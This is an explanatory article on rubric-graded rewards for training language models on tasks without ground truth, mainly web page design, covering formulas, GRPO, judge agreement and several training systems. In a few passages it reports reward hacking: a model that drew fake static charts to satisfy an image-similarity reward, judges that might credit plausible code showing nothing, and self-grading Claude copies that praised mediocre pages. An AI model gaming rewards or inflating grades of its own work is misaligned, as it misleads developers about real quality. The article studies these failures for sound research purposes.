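# Rubric-graded rewards for tasks with no ground truth, such as interface design

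## What is a rubric reward, and why does interface design need one?

A rubric reward is a score used to train a language model on tasks that have no correct answer to check against. A person or a model writes a list of criteria for the work, a second language model judges which criteria each attempt meets, and a formula combines those judgments into one number. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempts that score well. Researchers have used the method on medical questions, long research reports and, more recently, web pages.

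Suppose a client wants a landing page, the page visitors reach from a link or an advertisement, where people can sign up for a small accounting app. The page could be long or short, dark or pale, built around a photograph or one sentence in large type, and a good designer could make any of these work. Many other pages would be plainly bad, for example because text runs across an image or the sign-up button sits three screens down. But nobody has a program that can check whether a page is the right one, as a calculator can confirm that 17 times 24 is 408.

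### Rewards from fixed checks

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) produces an output (a rollout) for a prompt. The output receives a numerical score (the reward), and training updates the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely. The developer's goals affect the policy only through the reward, so the source of the reward matters a great deal.

In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a fixed check. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave this method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A function compares the model's answer with the known one, or tests whether the output meets a stated constraint, and gives a set reward for success and nothing otherwise. Such a check always returns the same result for the same output and is hard to exploit. According to Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, that reliability let developers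 run this kind of training at large scale without it becoming unstable.

A program can use fixed rules to check some things about a landing page, such as whether the code builds, the page opens without errors and the button responds to a click. *WebGen-R1* (2026), which trains models to generate whole websites, makes a similar distinction between function, which rules can verify, and looks and ease of use, which depend on subjective perception.

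A program can check some aspects of design quality. Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it can compute text contrast, adherence to a spacing scale and whether the content spills sideways on a phone from the rendered page. Other qualities need judgment but break down into questions that a judge can check, and a few show up only when two designs are compared side by side. Choubey and colleagues argue that design quality has no single correct answer but is not arbitrary, since experienced designers agree on many failures, such as weak hierarchy or cramped spacing. If that is right, a reward can measure design quality even without an answer key.

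Rewarding a page for resembling one good reference page makes sense when the task is to reproduce a given screenshot in code, but not when the request is open-ended. *AesCode* (2026) argues that when the reference designs are themselves generated images, rewarding similarity would penalize valid alternatives and encourage the policy to copy the reference's mistakes.

### Rewards from judgment

The older approach to open-ended tasks is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators choose between pairs of outputs, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and supplies the reward. This works for anything on which people can express a preference, but it requires many comparisons, and the reward model gives a score without reasons. A developer who wants less weight on photographs and more on legible text has no written criteria to edit. Wolfe notes that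 reward models can also learn to favor accidental features of the preferred outputs, such as their length or formatting.

A language model, called the judge, can evaluate outputs in place of the annotators. Given the request, it can pick the better of two outputs (pairwise comparison) or rate one output by itself (pointwise scoring), often on a scale from 1 to 10 (a Likert score, after the survey scale). Developers sometimes also give it a reference answer to compare against. This kind of judge needs only a prompt, not preference data. But a prompt that asks how good a page is, from 1 to 10, doesn't define "good", so the score depends on how the judge interprets the word.

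Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran into this in a system it described in March 2026, in which one copy of Claude designs web pages and another grades them. Models that graded their own work praised it confidently even when it was mediocre, and the engineer who built the system found that separating the designer from the grader did not by itself remove the leniency. It helped to ask whether the page follows stated principles instead of "Is this design beautiful?", which is hard to answer consistently. The engineer wrote four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality) and emphasized the first two because Claude already did well on the others. The system used prompts and revisions without changing Claude's parameters, but a rubric reward likewise replaces one vague question with several that a judge can answer.

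### The formula, on four pages

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with weights. For the accounting app, a developer might write four:

- The sign-up button is visible without scrolling (weight 3).
- The text has readable contrast (weight 2).
- The spacing is consistent (weight 1).
- Text overlaps other elements (weight −2).

The overlap criterion has a negative weight because it describes a fault, and a page earns those points by avoiding it. The judge answers yes or no to each item. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule for combining the answers:

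**R = (sum of positive weights met + sum of absolute negative weights avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)**

The denominator here is 3 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 8. Dividing by it keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so that prompts with long and short rubrics pay on the same scale. Suppose the policy produces four pages:

| Page | What the judge finds | Points out of 8 | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
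| A | Meets everything | 8 | 1 | 1.26 |
| B | Inconsistent spacing | 7 | 0.875 | 0.63 |
| C | Poor contrast, overlapping text | 4 | 0.5 | −1.26 |
| D | No visible sign-up button | 5 | 0.625 | −0.63 |

The weights express design opinions, and a developer can easily choose weights that don't match their own. Page D scores higher than page C, which is only ugly and hard to read, even though nobody can find D's sign-up button and a landing page with that flaw has arguably failed at its one job. A developer who agrees has to raise the button's weight above 4 or make the whole reward zero when the button can't be found. An empty page earns 0.25 even if the judge fails it on the three positive items, because it has no overlapping text.

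In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained a model to write researched reports, the judge could give an item full, half or no credit. Half credit for spacing would raise page B's score from 0.875 to about 0.94.

The last column of the table belongs to the training method. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, came out of *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and measures each one against the rest:

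**advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards**

The four pages average 0.75, with a standard deviation of about 0.198, so page A's advantage is 0.25 / 0.198, or about 1.26. A positive advantage makes a page's tokens (the small pieces of text and code that the model emits) more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Every token in a page receives the same advantage, so the update to page C does not single out the line of code that pushed the text over the image. The policy has to learn which code causes the fault from many pages, some with the fault and some without.

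PPO, an earlier method, trains a second network about the size of the policy to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves substantial memory and computation. Two other terms in GRPO's objective limit how far each update moves the policy and how far the policy drifts from a fixed reference model.

Grading on a curve like this discards the size of the differences between rubric scores. If the four pages had scored 0.76, 0.755, 0.74 and 0.745, their advantages would have been the same as in the table. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a smaller spread within the group means a larger advantage. When the pages are nearly alike, small inconsistencies in the judge can therefore set the direction of training. When every page in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group. Choubey and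 colleagues adjust the difficulty of their tasks during training so that roughly half the attempts succeed, which gives each group the best chance of containing both good and bad pages.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Researchers were using written criteria to train language models well before 2025. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the practice from Constitutional AI (2022), in which a fixed set of principles guided a model's feedback on other outputs, to Rule Based Rewards (2024), which used composable written rules as rewards for safe behavior. A constitution applies the same principles to every prompt, so criteria specific to a question about kidney stones or a landing page for an accounting app have to be derived from the prompt.

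The current method took shape in July 2025 at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt its own rubric and used the resulting score as the reward under GRPO. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts and had OpenAI models write the rubrics. The instructions asked for 7 to 20 items per prompt, each understandable without outside knowledge and labeled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The rubrics averaged 7.5 items, near the low end of that range.

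Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning rubric items into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge assesses each item separately and a weighted sum combines the results, much as in the landing-page example. Essential items had a weight of 1.0, Important 0.7, Optional 0.3 and Pitfall 0.9. They phrased the pitfalls as things to get right ("avoids misinformation"), so they needed no negative weights. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole labeled list and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. A verifiable reward is the smallest possible rubric under explicit aggregation, with one criterion, a weight of 1 and a fixed check in place of the judge.

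Implicit aggregation did better overall, but it leaves the arithmetic to the judge, which is a drawback for anyone drawn to rubrics because the arithmetic can be inspected. Explicit aggregation shows which items a page failed and lets a developer change their importance, but Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune, and left the choice of method to depend on the application. Explicit aggregation also needs about 120 separate verdicts from the judge for an average rubric with 16 rollouts per prompt, as in their experiments, compared with 16 ratings for implicit aggregation.

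The policy in these experiments was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap one. Compared with the same policy trained on plain Likert scores, the implicit method gained up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading rubrics by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. I would trust the smaller gain more, because GPQA-Diamond answers are either right or wrong. HealthBench is graded by rubric, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so part of the 31% may reflect a policy that had learned what this judge scores highly.

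The comparison also changes when the Likert judge gets help. Over a judge that could see a reference answer, the implicit method's gains were consistent but small. A separate experiment, with 1,000 HealthBench prompts held out for testing, shows how much the reference matters:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Likert judge alone | 23.9% |
| Likert judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
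| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method scored only 0.3 points above the reference-guided judge, which is hard to call a lead, though they describe it as significant. Comparing the first and third rows is more useful for design. A rubric that a model wrote without any reference still added about 8 points over simply asking for a score.

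In another set of runs, covering more criteria seems to have mattered more than weighting them precisely, at least in medicine. A full rubric scored 37.2%, and a version without the importance labels scored 38.8%. Keeping only the Essential items lowered the score to 34.9%. Removing just the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls had little effect because it is hard for a model to anticipate which mistakes another model will make.

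One of their sample rubrics shows what a reference answer contributes. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends a cautious partial dose of about 150, so one Essential item requires the response to recommend about 150 milliequivalents over four hours. Because the rubric already includes the hard part of the grading, which is determining the right dose, the judge only has to check for a number.

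The landing page has no comparable reference answer to establish that the headline should be 48 pixels high or that the page should have three sections. A rubric that copied such details from one good page would again reward resemblance to that page. Generic criteria look unpromising too. Gunjal and colleagues also tested a fixed list of four, such as being concise and free of factual errors, and it did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Choubey and colleagues, who applied the method to web pages, give every design brief its own weighted rubric, with negative items for pitfalls, but the criteria have to come from a source other than a model answer.

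### Agreement with people

However good the criteria, a rubric reward is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and a policy can learn to please the judge without improving the page, a failure known as reward hacking. A first test of any judge is therefore whether it gives the verdicts that people give. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which judge and human say the same thing. Its weakness is that two raters who both say "pass" most of the time will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

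**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose a designer and a judge each rule on one criterion for 100 pages:

| Pages that each of them passes | Pages on which they agree | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84 | 50 | 0.68 |
| 90 | 84 | 82 | 0.11 |

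The chance figure in the second row is 0.9 × 0.9 for joint passes plus 0.1 × 0.1 for joint fails. Both rows have an agreement rate of 84%, but the judge in the second row is barely better than a coin weighted to come up "pass" nine times in ten.

Published figures show the same pattern, less starkly. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a judge whose agreement rate was 0.80 but whose kappa was 0.59 on the same data, because one rating category dominated. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers with expert verdicts. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an agreement rate of 85% and a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement doesn't explain all of that gap. The agreement rate leaves out the comparisons that the experts called ties, and 85% agreement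 on evenly split two-way choices would give a kappa of about 0.70.

Many design criteria describe faults that most pages avoid, so their labels tend to be lopsided. If a designer finds no overlapping text on 90 of 100 pages, a judge that never reports an overlap agrees with the designer 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0. Its reward carries no useful signal on that criterion, because it adds the same two points to every page in the group and GRPO removes them when it subtracts the group mean.

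## How does a rendered page become a reward?

The four landing pages in the worked example came with their faults already listed. In training, nobody supplies that list. The policy writes a few thousand tokens of code, and a chain of programs and judges turns the code into a number. For the accounting-app request, one training step runs like this:

1. The policy receives the request and writes several complete versions of the page, usually 8 or 16.
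2. A program builds each version and opens it in a headless browser, which runs without a visible window.
3. The browser saves one or more screenshots, along with the error log and the position of every element.
4. Fixed checks run on the code, the log and the positions. In most systems a page that fails to open gets a reward of zero and goes no further.
5. A judge that can read images grades the screenshots.
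6. A formula combines the checks and the judge's verdicts into one reward per page.
7. GRPO compares the rewards within the group and updates the policy.

Four systems turn a rendered page into a reward in different ways. *ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one judge's score and replaces it with zero when the page does not render. *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains the AesCoder models with separate agents for execution, static appearance and interaction. *WebGen-R1* uses a single grade from 0 to 5, guided by four named qualities. *AesCode*, a separate project from AesCoder, combines six fixed checks with a list of yes/no questions about the picture.

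### Getting the page to open

The same code has to produce the same picture every time. If a font or photograph comes from another website and that site is slow, the page's score changes for a reason unrelated to the policy. Li and colleagues therefore cut the browser off from the network, replace outside fonts and images with local copies, and fix the random seeds behind timers and animations. *AesCode* also serves its resources locally. When its judge times out, *AesCode* records an infrastructure failure and does not take points off the page.

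*WebGen-R1* generates multi-page sites, where one missing file can keep the whole site from working. Each site starts from a template for React, a common library for building web interfaces. The template supplies the build settings and the skeleton, and the policy fills in the pages. A quick check confirms that the required files and commands are present before the slower steps of installing, building and rendering. A site that fails at any of these points gets 0 without being judged.

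Xiao and colleagues had the opposite problem. Browsers will display their single-file HTML pages even with many errors, so whether a page opens is a poor test. They run a syntax checker instead and award 1 or −1. *AesCode* grades failure by degree. A blank page gets zero for execution, a page with one fatal JavaScript error gets 0.67, and a page with two gets 0.45.

In ReLook, Li and colleagues take three screenshots of each page and give zero reward if any of them is invalid. This rule is meant to prevent reward hacking, because the judge reads the code as well as the screenshots and might otherwise give credit to plausible code that displays nothing. Adding the rule raised their model's score from 24.9 to 25.8 out of 100 on ArtifactsBench-Lite, a sample of 300 front-end tasks. During training, the share of pages that rendered rose from about 40% to about 80%, though the prompts also included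 an instruction to write code that a browser can run.

A hard zero for a page that fails to open also changes the advantages of the other pages in its group. Suppose four pages earn 0, 3.5, 4 and 4.5 on a five-point scale. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation about 1.77, so their advantages are −1.70, 0.28, 0.57 and 0.85. The page that scored 3.5 gets a small push upward because it opened. If the broken page had not been in the group, the 3.5 page's advantage would have been −1.22. Training therefore mostly rewards pages for opening while many still fail, and differences in design count for more once failures are rare.

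### Showing it to the judge

A single screenshot can't show motion, so ReLook takes screenshots right after loading, one second later and two seconds later, and the judge scores all three together in one call. *WebGen-R1* captures several pages of the site. Xiao and colleagues capture the full length of the page.

The instructions given to the judge vary more than the pictures do. *WebGen-R1* has GPT-4o assess successful rendering, content relevance, layout harmony, and "Modernness & Beauty". The prompt explains each quality with a question or two and describes what a page at each grade looks like. The judge then writes a few paragraphs of analysis and gives one overall grade. This resembles the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues tested, except that every request gets the same four qualities. Because there is only one grade, a cluttered site with relevant content might get the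 same 3 as a tidy site missing half its content.

AesCoder's static agent, which runs on GPT-5, gives up to 40 points for following the request, 30 for aesthetics and readability, and 30 for structure. Only the total goes into the reward. The prompt includes repeated warnings against inflating scores and an instruction to use the whole scale.

None of this establishes whether the page works. WebGen-R1's prompt covers whether elements such as search bars are "logically placed and functional", but a screenshot can only show whether they are logically placed. So Xiao and colleagues added an agent that uses GPT-4o to operate the page through WebVoyager, a browser-control framework. The agent lists the interactions that matter most for the request, tries up to three of them, and compares the screenshots before and after each one. The page earns a point for each interaction that works, such as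 a menu that opens correctly.

The agent also makes mistakes, and a good menu scores 0 if the agent clicks the wrong element. Xiao and colleagues argue that a page which confuses the agent may be badly designed anyway, which is probably true of some pages but unfair to others. They limited the number of interactions to three because such agents still failed often.

*WebGen-R1* rejected this kind of agent for training as too slow, expensive and unreliable, and used one only to test the finished model. Its training reward for functionality is 1 if the logs contain no errors and 0 otherwise. This takes far less compute but is a much weaker test of whether the site works, since a sign-up button with no code behind it produces no error.

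ReLook uses its judge for advice as well as scores. The policy can ask for written feedback and revise the page. Its reward is the average score of the successive versions, multiplied by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as the output grows from 12,000 to 14,000 tokens. Revisions often made pages worse. Li and colleagues first penalized bad revisions, which led the policy to ask for feedback less often. Instead, they then accepted a revision only if it beat the best score so far, with up to ten attempts per round. The judge's feedback appears within the policy's output, so GRPO skips those tokens to avoid giving the policy credit or blame for them.

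Judging takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues used 64 GPUs, half of them to run the judge, and each training step took 80 minutes.

### Programs for some criteria, a judge for the rest

*AesCode* divides the work most finely. It trains models to write posters, slides and dashboards as code, with an image generator's version of the same request as visual inspiration. During training, GPT-5.5 turns the request and the generated picture into a design graph. The nodes of the graph are elements such as a headline, a card or a chart, and its edges are relations between them, such as "contains", "is aligned with" or "is the next step after". Each node also carries properties such as position and color. Where a program can measure a property, a program does so:

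| Check | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Execution | Whether the page renders, and how many fatal errors it has |
| Text | Whether the required words appear, without overlapping or running off the canvas |
| Boundary | How much of any overflowing element stays on the canvas, and whether the canvas has the right shape |
| Tables and charts | Whether the data in the table or chart match the request |
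| Layout | Whether blocks of text sit near their positions in the generated picture |
| Whitespace | Whether full and empty areas fall where they do in the generated picture |

The other properties become yes/no questions, about 14 per page, and nearly every question names the part of the graph it tests. For example, a question might be whether the steps of a timeline follow the right order along their connecting arrows. GPT-5.5 answers all the questions in one call, and the share the page passes is the seventh score.

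The last two rows of the table partly conflict with AesCode's own objection to rewarding resemblance. A page can use different colors and typefaces from the generated picture, but it loses points for putting its text in a different place, even a better one. The judge, by contrast, is given only the policy's page and the questions, so the picture affects its verdicts only through what the questions ask about.

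AesCode also shows how a reward based only on the picture can fail. In one experiment, the same 8-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce the generated pictures, first from examples and then with image similarity as the reward. Its visual score rose from 44.7% to 65.7%. But of 89 requests that called for a chart or table, it produced a working chart for only 8, down from 73 before training. For the rest, it drew static shapes that looked like charts but contained no chart data. A program that reads the chart's data catches this, while a judge looking at a screenshot may have no way to notice.

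Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, turned this division of labor into a general method, RLR3. Each rubric criterion has a tag indicating whether a program can check it. If so, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the correct value. If not, the language model judges the response and gives no credit, half credit or full credit. The extracting model may report only a value, because a verdict such as "the man is wearing a red hat" would make the supposedly fixed check depend on the model's judgment.

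Yu and colleagues also limit what each model receives. The extractor does not get the right answer, because it might copy that answer instead of extracting one from the response. Neither the extractor nor the judge gets the image that the question is about, because a judge that can work out the answer from it may credit a response that never gave it. A judge of web pages has to see the page, but AesCode's decision to withhold the generated picture follows similar reasoning.

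On the landing page, a model could identify the sign-up button, and a program could compare the button's position with the height of the screen. A program could check text contrast without a model. The judge would decide whether the headline stands out. RLR3 also marks some criteria as essential, and its reward drops to zero if the response fails any of them or only partly meets two or more. If the button were marked essential, the page without a visible sign-up button could no longer outscore the page whose only fault was being ugly.

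RLR3's results come from questions about images and from mathematics, so they provide little evidence about design. Across 15 benchmarks, RLR3 averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training on verifiable rewards alone, depending on the training data.

### Adding up scores that vary by different amounts

Most of these systems combine their scores in a weighted sum. *WebGen-R1* starts with a visual grade of up to 5, then adds 0.1 for error-free logs and 0.1 for planning inside the required tags. Raising the visual grade from 3 to 4 therefore adds ten times as much reward as eliminating every error. Xiao and colleagues give appearance a weight of 0.8 and the other two agents 0.1 each. The static agent marks out of 100 and the interactive agent out of 3, so unless the scores are first put on a common scale, appearance counts for even more than its 0.8 weight.

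When *WebGen-R1* put more weight on function, measured by error-free logs, the share of sites that passed its functional tests tended to fall, at least while the weight on planning was small. This may be partly because a site that does less has fewer chances to produce an error.

Even with equal weights and a common scale, one score can drown out another. GRPO looks only at differences within a group, so the score that varies most among the pages has the most influence. Suppose four new pages receive these scores from the fixed checks (rules) and from the judge (appearance):

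| Page | Rules | Appearance | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −1.18 | 0.07 |
| F | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.78 | −0.32 |
| G | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| H | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.18 | −0.07 |

The sum ranks the pages exactly as the rules do, because the rules scores vary about four and a half times as much as the judge's appearance scores. As a result, Page H gets the strongest encouragement even though it is the ugliest of the four.

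The last column comes from GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2026 and *AesCode* adopted. GDPO treats each kind of score as a channel and applies GRPO's advantage formula to each channel separately. The page's advantage is the average over the channels that apply, so a poster without a chart has no chart channel in its average. For page E, the rules channel gives (0.2 − 0.6) / 0.316 = −1.26 and the appearance channel gives (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.071 = 1.41, which average to about 0.07. Page G now has the highest advantage because it scores well on the rules and no worse than average on appearance, while page H's advantage drops below zero.

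In AesCode, the 8-billion-parameter model's visual score was 75.8% with separate normalization, against 70.7% with ordinary GRPO on a single combined reward. Its average score on the fixed checks barely changed (90.3% against 90.1%). Scores in the different channels also improved at different speeds. Execution was near its maximum before reinforcement learning began, required text and charts improved quickly, and the design channels were still improving when training stopped.

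The drawback is that GRPO now magnifies small differences, including judge errors, in each channel separately, even when the pages differ clearly in the others. Suppose there are eight equally good pages and a list of 14 questions, roughly AesCode's setup. If the judge gets one question wrong on one page, that page's advantage on the visual channel is −2.65, while the other seven each get 0.38. Averaging over seven channels shrinks the penalty to −0.38, which is still larger in size than any advantage in the last column of the table.

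Fixed checks can tolerate this magnification better because they give the same result every time, so a small difference in how much of a table runs off the canvas is at least real. A small spread in the judge's scores may not reflect a real difference.

Yu and colleagues also stretch scores within a group, but they limit the range. If every page in a group is above a passing threshold, their formula spreads the scores from 0.5 to 1. If every page is below it, the scores run from 0 to 0.5, so the least bad page in a bad group can't get full marks. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The stretching still magnifies small errors, in this case from 0.02 to 0.25.

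Normalizing scores separately still leaves the weights to be chosen. AesCode's simple average gives whitespace the same weight as all 14 questions about the rest of the design combined.

### What the training gained

All four systems report better-looking pages after training. In three of them the policy first learned from examples written by stronger models (fine-tuning), and only then from the reward:

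| System and measure | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLook, 7B, visual score out of 100 | 21.6 | no such stage | 25.4 |
| AesCoder, 4B, static score out of 100 | 73.3 | 78.1 | 81.9 |
| AesCoder, 7B, static score out of 100 | 46.3 | 78.5 | 81.2 |
| WebGen-R1, 7B, grade out of 5 | 2.73 | 3.24 | 3.94 |
| AesCode, 8B, visual score in % | 44.7 | 65.9 | 75.8 |

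The scales are not comparable between systems, but each row shows what share of the gain came from each stage. Of the 35 points that AesCoder's 7-billion-parameter model gained, 32 came from imitating examples. But this split depends partly on the order of the stages. When *AesCode* used reinforcement learning without training on examples first, the visual score reached 69.9%, higher than with examples alone.

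The two stages can also depend on each other. In *WebGen-R1*, 30.6% of the starting model's sites rendered. Fine-tuning alone left that figure at 30.7%, reinforcement learning alone lowered it to 26.8%, and doing both raised it to 95.9%. This is arguably the project's most solid result, since checking whether a site renders doesn't require a judge.

The improvement in looks is harder to interpret. The same version of GPT-4o supplied the reward during training and the grades afterward, so WebGen-R1's appearance score of 3.94 measures what training optimized. That score put the 7-billion-parameter model ahead of all 15 models in the comparison, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.90. The trained model passed 29.2% of functional tests, up from 1.6%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 57.7%. Those tests also relied on an agent running on GPT-4o. In the human study, three front-end developers rated 101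 sites, and their ratings correlated with the reward at 0.76. That supports the reward as a measure, but the developers were not asked whether they preferred the trained model's sites to the starting model's.

AesCoder has the same weakness. Xiao and colleagues evaluated it on OpenDesign, their own benchmark of 840 page requests, which is scored by the same static and interactive agents that supplied the reward. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 81.9 for static appearance, slightly above the 81.0 of GPT-5, which did the grading. Human evaluators were less favorable, but on 100 requests AesCoder still won over 55% of comparisons with two open models of about 30 billion parameters, and close to half of those with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. That is a strong result for a model of its size, but the evaluators never compared the final model with the fine-tuned one, so it doesn't separate the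 effects of the two training stages.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether rendering the page helped. In one variant, the judge graded the HTML only as text. The smaller model reached 79.0, about a point above fine-tuning alone, and the larger one got slightly worse. Seeing and operating the page seems to matter a great deal, although the comparison favors the full system because it was trained on judgments from the same agents that graded the test.

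*AesCode* keeps training and evaluation further apart. Its test questions come from the request alone and differ from those used in training, which also draw on the generated picture. That makes its comparison of rewards more useful than most. Each row below shows the 8-billion-parameter model's visual score under a different reward:

| Reward | Visual score |
|---|---|
| Fixed checks without layout and whitespace | 66.6% |
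| All six fixed checks | 68.1% |
| Six checks and one overall grade from a judge | 68.9% |
| Six checks and image similarity | 70.5% |
| Six checks and yes/no questions written without a graph | 72.6% |
| Six checks and yes/no questions tied to the graph | 75.8% |

Adding an overall grade from a judge to the fixed checks raised the score by less than a point, while adding the questions tied to the graph raised it by nearly eight. Some of that advantage may arise because the test is also a list of yes/no questions for a vision model, and the policy was trained on similar questions. But the larger 32-billion-parameter version also improved on its starting model on all 14 measures from three outside benchmarks, including color harmony and the accuracy of rebuilt web pages. In a blinded study, people found its designs about as attractive as GPT-5.5's.

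ReLook separates the two judges most clearly. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, supplied the reward, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the final scoring. Changing judges removes the quirks of one model, but not any biases the two may share. ReLook's gains are also the smallest of the four. Li and colleagues emphasize a score of 27.9, but that version still calls the judge while it works and takes 123 seconds per request. Without the judge, the model takes 18 seconds and scores 25.4, only half a point more than a model trained on the visual score with no revision loop.

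ReLook's human study is the most direct test of whether training helped, because it compares the trained model with the same model before training. Five annotators ran both models' pages for 100 tasks without knowing which model had made each page. By majority vote, ReLook's page was better on 50 tasks, equal on 30 and worse on 20.

Li and colleagues also tested their models on FullStack-Bench-Html, a set of front-end tasks scored by unit tests, with no visual judge. ReLook raised the pass rate from 65.0% to 67.5%. Training on the visual score alone, without the revision loop, lowered it to 63.3%, even though Gemini rated that model's pages higher than before. A higher visual score can therefore come with code that fails more tests. This doesn't always happen, since the same training raised a Llama model's pass rate from 57.5% to 61.8%.

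## Where do the criteria come from when there is no model answer?

Gunjal and colleagues got their best model-written medical rubrics by basing the criteria on reference answers. A developer grading landing pages needs another source, and researchers have used four. The table gives an invented example of each for the accounting app's page.

| Source | What the writer of the rubric works from | Example criterion | What can go wrong |
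|---|---|---|---|
| House rubric | The developer's general standards | The most important element stands out | It is too vague to separate two decent pages |
| The prompt alone | The client's request | The first screen explains what the app does | It covers what the client asked for but says little about looks |
| A contrast | A better page and a worse one | The headline sits on a plain background | It turns a habit of the better page into a requirement |
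| Several models | Lists from different models, merged | The sign-up button is the only filled button on the first screen | It becomes strict enough to rule out other good pages |

### One rubric for every request

A house rubric is the simplest of these, because the developer writes it once. The four qualities that WebGen-R1's judge looks for are an example from web design. Inclusion AI, which develops the Ling language models, built a broader one called RubriX for writing and other subjective text. Its technical report, *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), lists the dimensions as clarity, coherence, creativity, emotional resonance, instruction adherence and domain-specific accuracy. There are versions for writing, translation, long answers and emotional conversations, among other tasks. (*RubriX* (2026), a judge model from a year later, is a different system.)

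RubriX guides a reward model that compares several responses to the same prompt with one another. *Every Activation Boosted* reports that these comparisons raised consistency scores by 2–10% in open-ended evaluations, but gives no separate figure for RubriX. For web pages, Inclusion AI has a judge rate a screenshot on aesthetic and usability criteria.

Because a house rubric never changes, a designer can write it with care and test the judge on it thoroughly. But terms like "clarity" and "emotional resonance" can be almost as vague as "good". A condolence letter and a wedding toast, for example, need very different kinds of emotional resonance.

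### Criteria from the prompt

A model can instead write a new rubric for each prompt. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *RubricRL* for models that generate images from text. They gave the prompt to OpenAI's o4-mini and asked for ten criteria covering aspects such as object counts, positions, legible text and aesthetics. They repeated the request several times with the aspects in a different order, pooled the results, and had o4-mini pick the ten most important. o4-mini then answered yes or no to each criterion for each image, and the share of yes answers became the reward.

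One prompt describes a pineapple with one beer bottle on its left and two on its right. A criterion such as "two bottles stand to the right of the pineapple" comes directly from the prompt, so writing it doesn't require a reference image.

Feng and colleagues compared this reward with six others on GenEval, a benchmark that tests whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. The score of their larger model, which has 3.8 billion parameters, rose from 76.2% to 84.7% with this reward and to 80.9% with the best of the others. Part of the gain came from generating 16 images per prompt and training on four selected from them, but without that selection the score was still 83.5%.

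The smaller model improved overall, but its counting score fell from 25.0% to 24.7%. The judge miscounted overlapping zebras and tangled bicycles, especially when the images were poor. Even a specific criterion can give a bad reward if the judge can't check it.

GenEval and the other benchmark they used mostly test whether an image matches its prompt, so we can learn little about beauty from these results. The method also works better with detailed prompts. The request for the accounting page doesn't specify where anything goes, and a model that has to write ten criteria for it may resort to "the layout is clean". Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, call this problem rubric drift and say that criteria written from the prompt alone often become generic, invented or disconnected from what models produce.

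### Criteria from better and worse outputs

One remedy is to show the rubric writer some real outputs. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a progression from rubrics based on the prompt, to rubrics based on pairs of outputs, to rubrics that change with the policy during training.

*QUBRIC* (2026), a method for text, shows how the second kind works. The rubric writer receives a question, a stronger response from a teacher model and a weaker one from the policy. It turns explicit constraints in the question into criteria, then adds criteria based on what the stronger response does well and what the weaker one gets wrong. Applied to two landing pages, the same procedure might produce a criterion against running text across a photograph, as the weaker page does. It might also produce a criterion requiring a dark background, just because the stronger page has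 one.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, object to any method that derives criteria by comparing outputs, because a comparison shows only how the observed outputs differ and can overlook a requirement that all of them meet or all of them miss. If the policy never states the app's price, comparing its pages will never produce the criterion "the page states the price".

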